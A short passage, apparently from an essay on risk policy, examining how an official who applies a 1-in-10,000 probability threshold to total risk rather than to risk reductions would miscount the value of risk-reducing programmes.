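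The official could apply the threshold to p instead of to the change in p. She would then count every reduction in full as long as p stayed above 1 in 10,000, and she would make the same decision about the 1,000 programmes whether they came separately or together. But if a programme lowered p from 1.005 in 10,000 to 0.995 in 10,000, she would credit it with preventing about 804,000 expected deaths instead of 8,000, because she would count the remaining risk as zero. She would then see no value in any further reduction. If p is 0.38% or 3%, though, one programme of this size would leave it far above the threshold.
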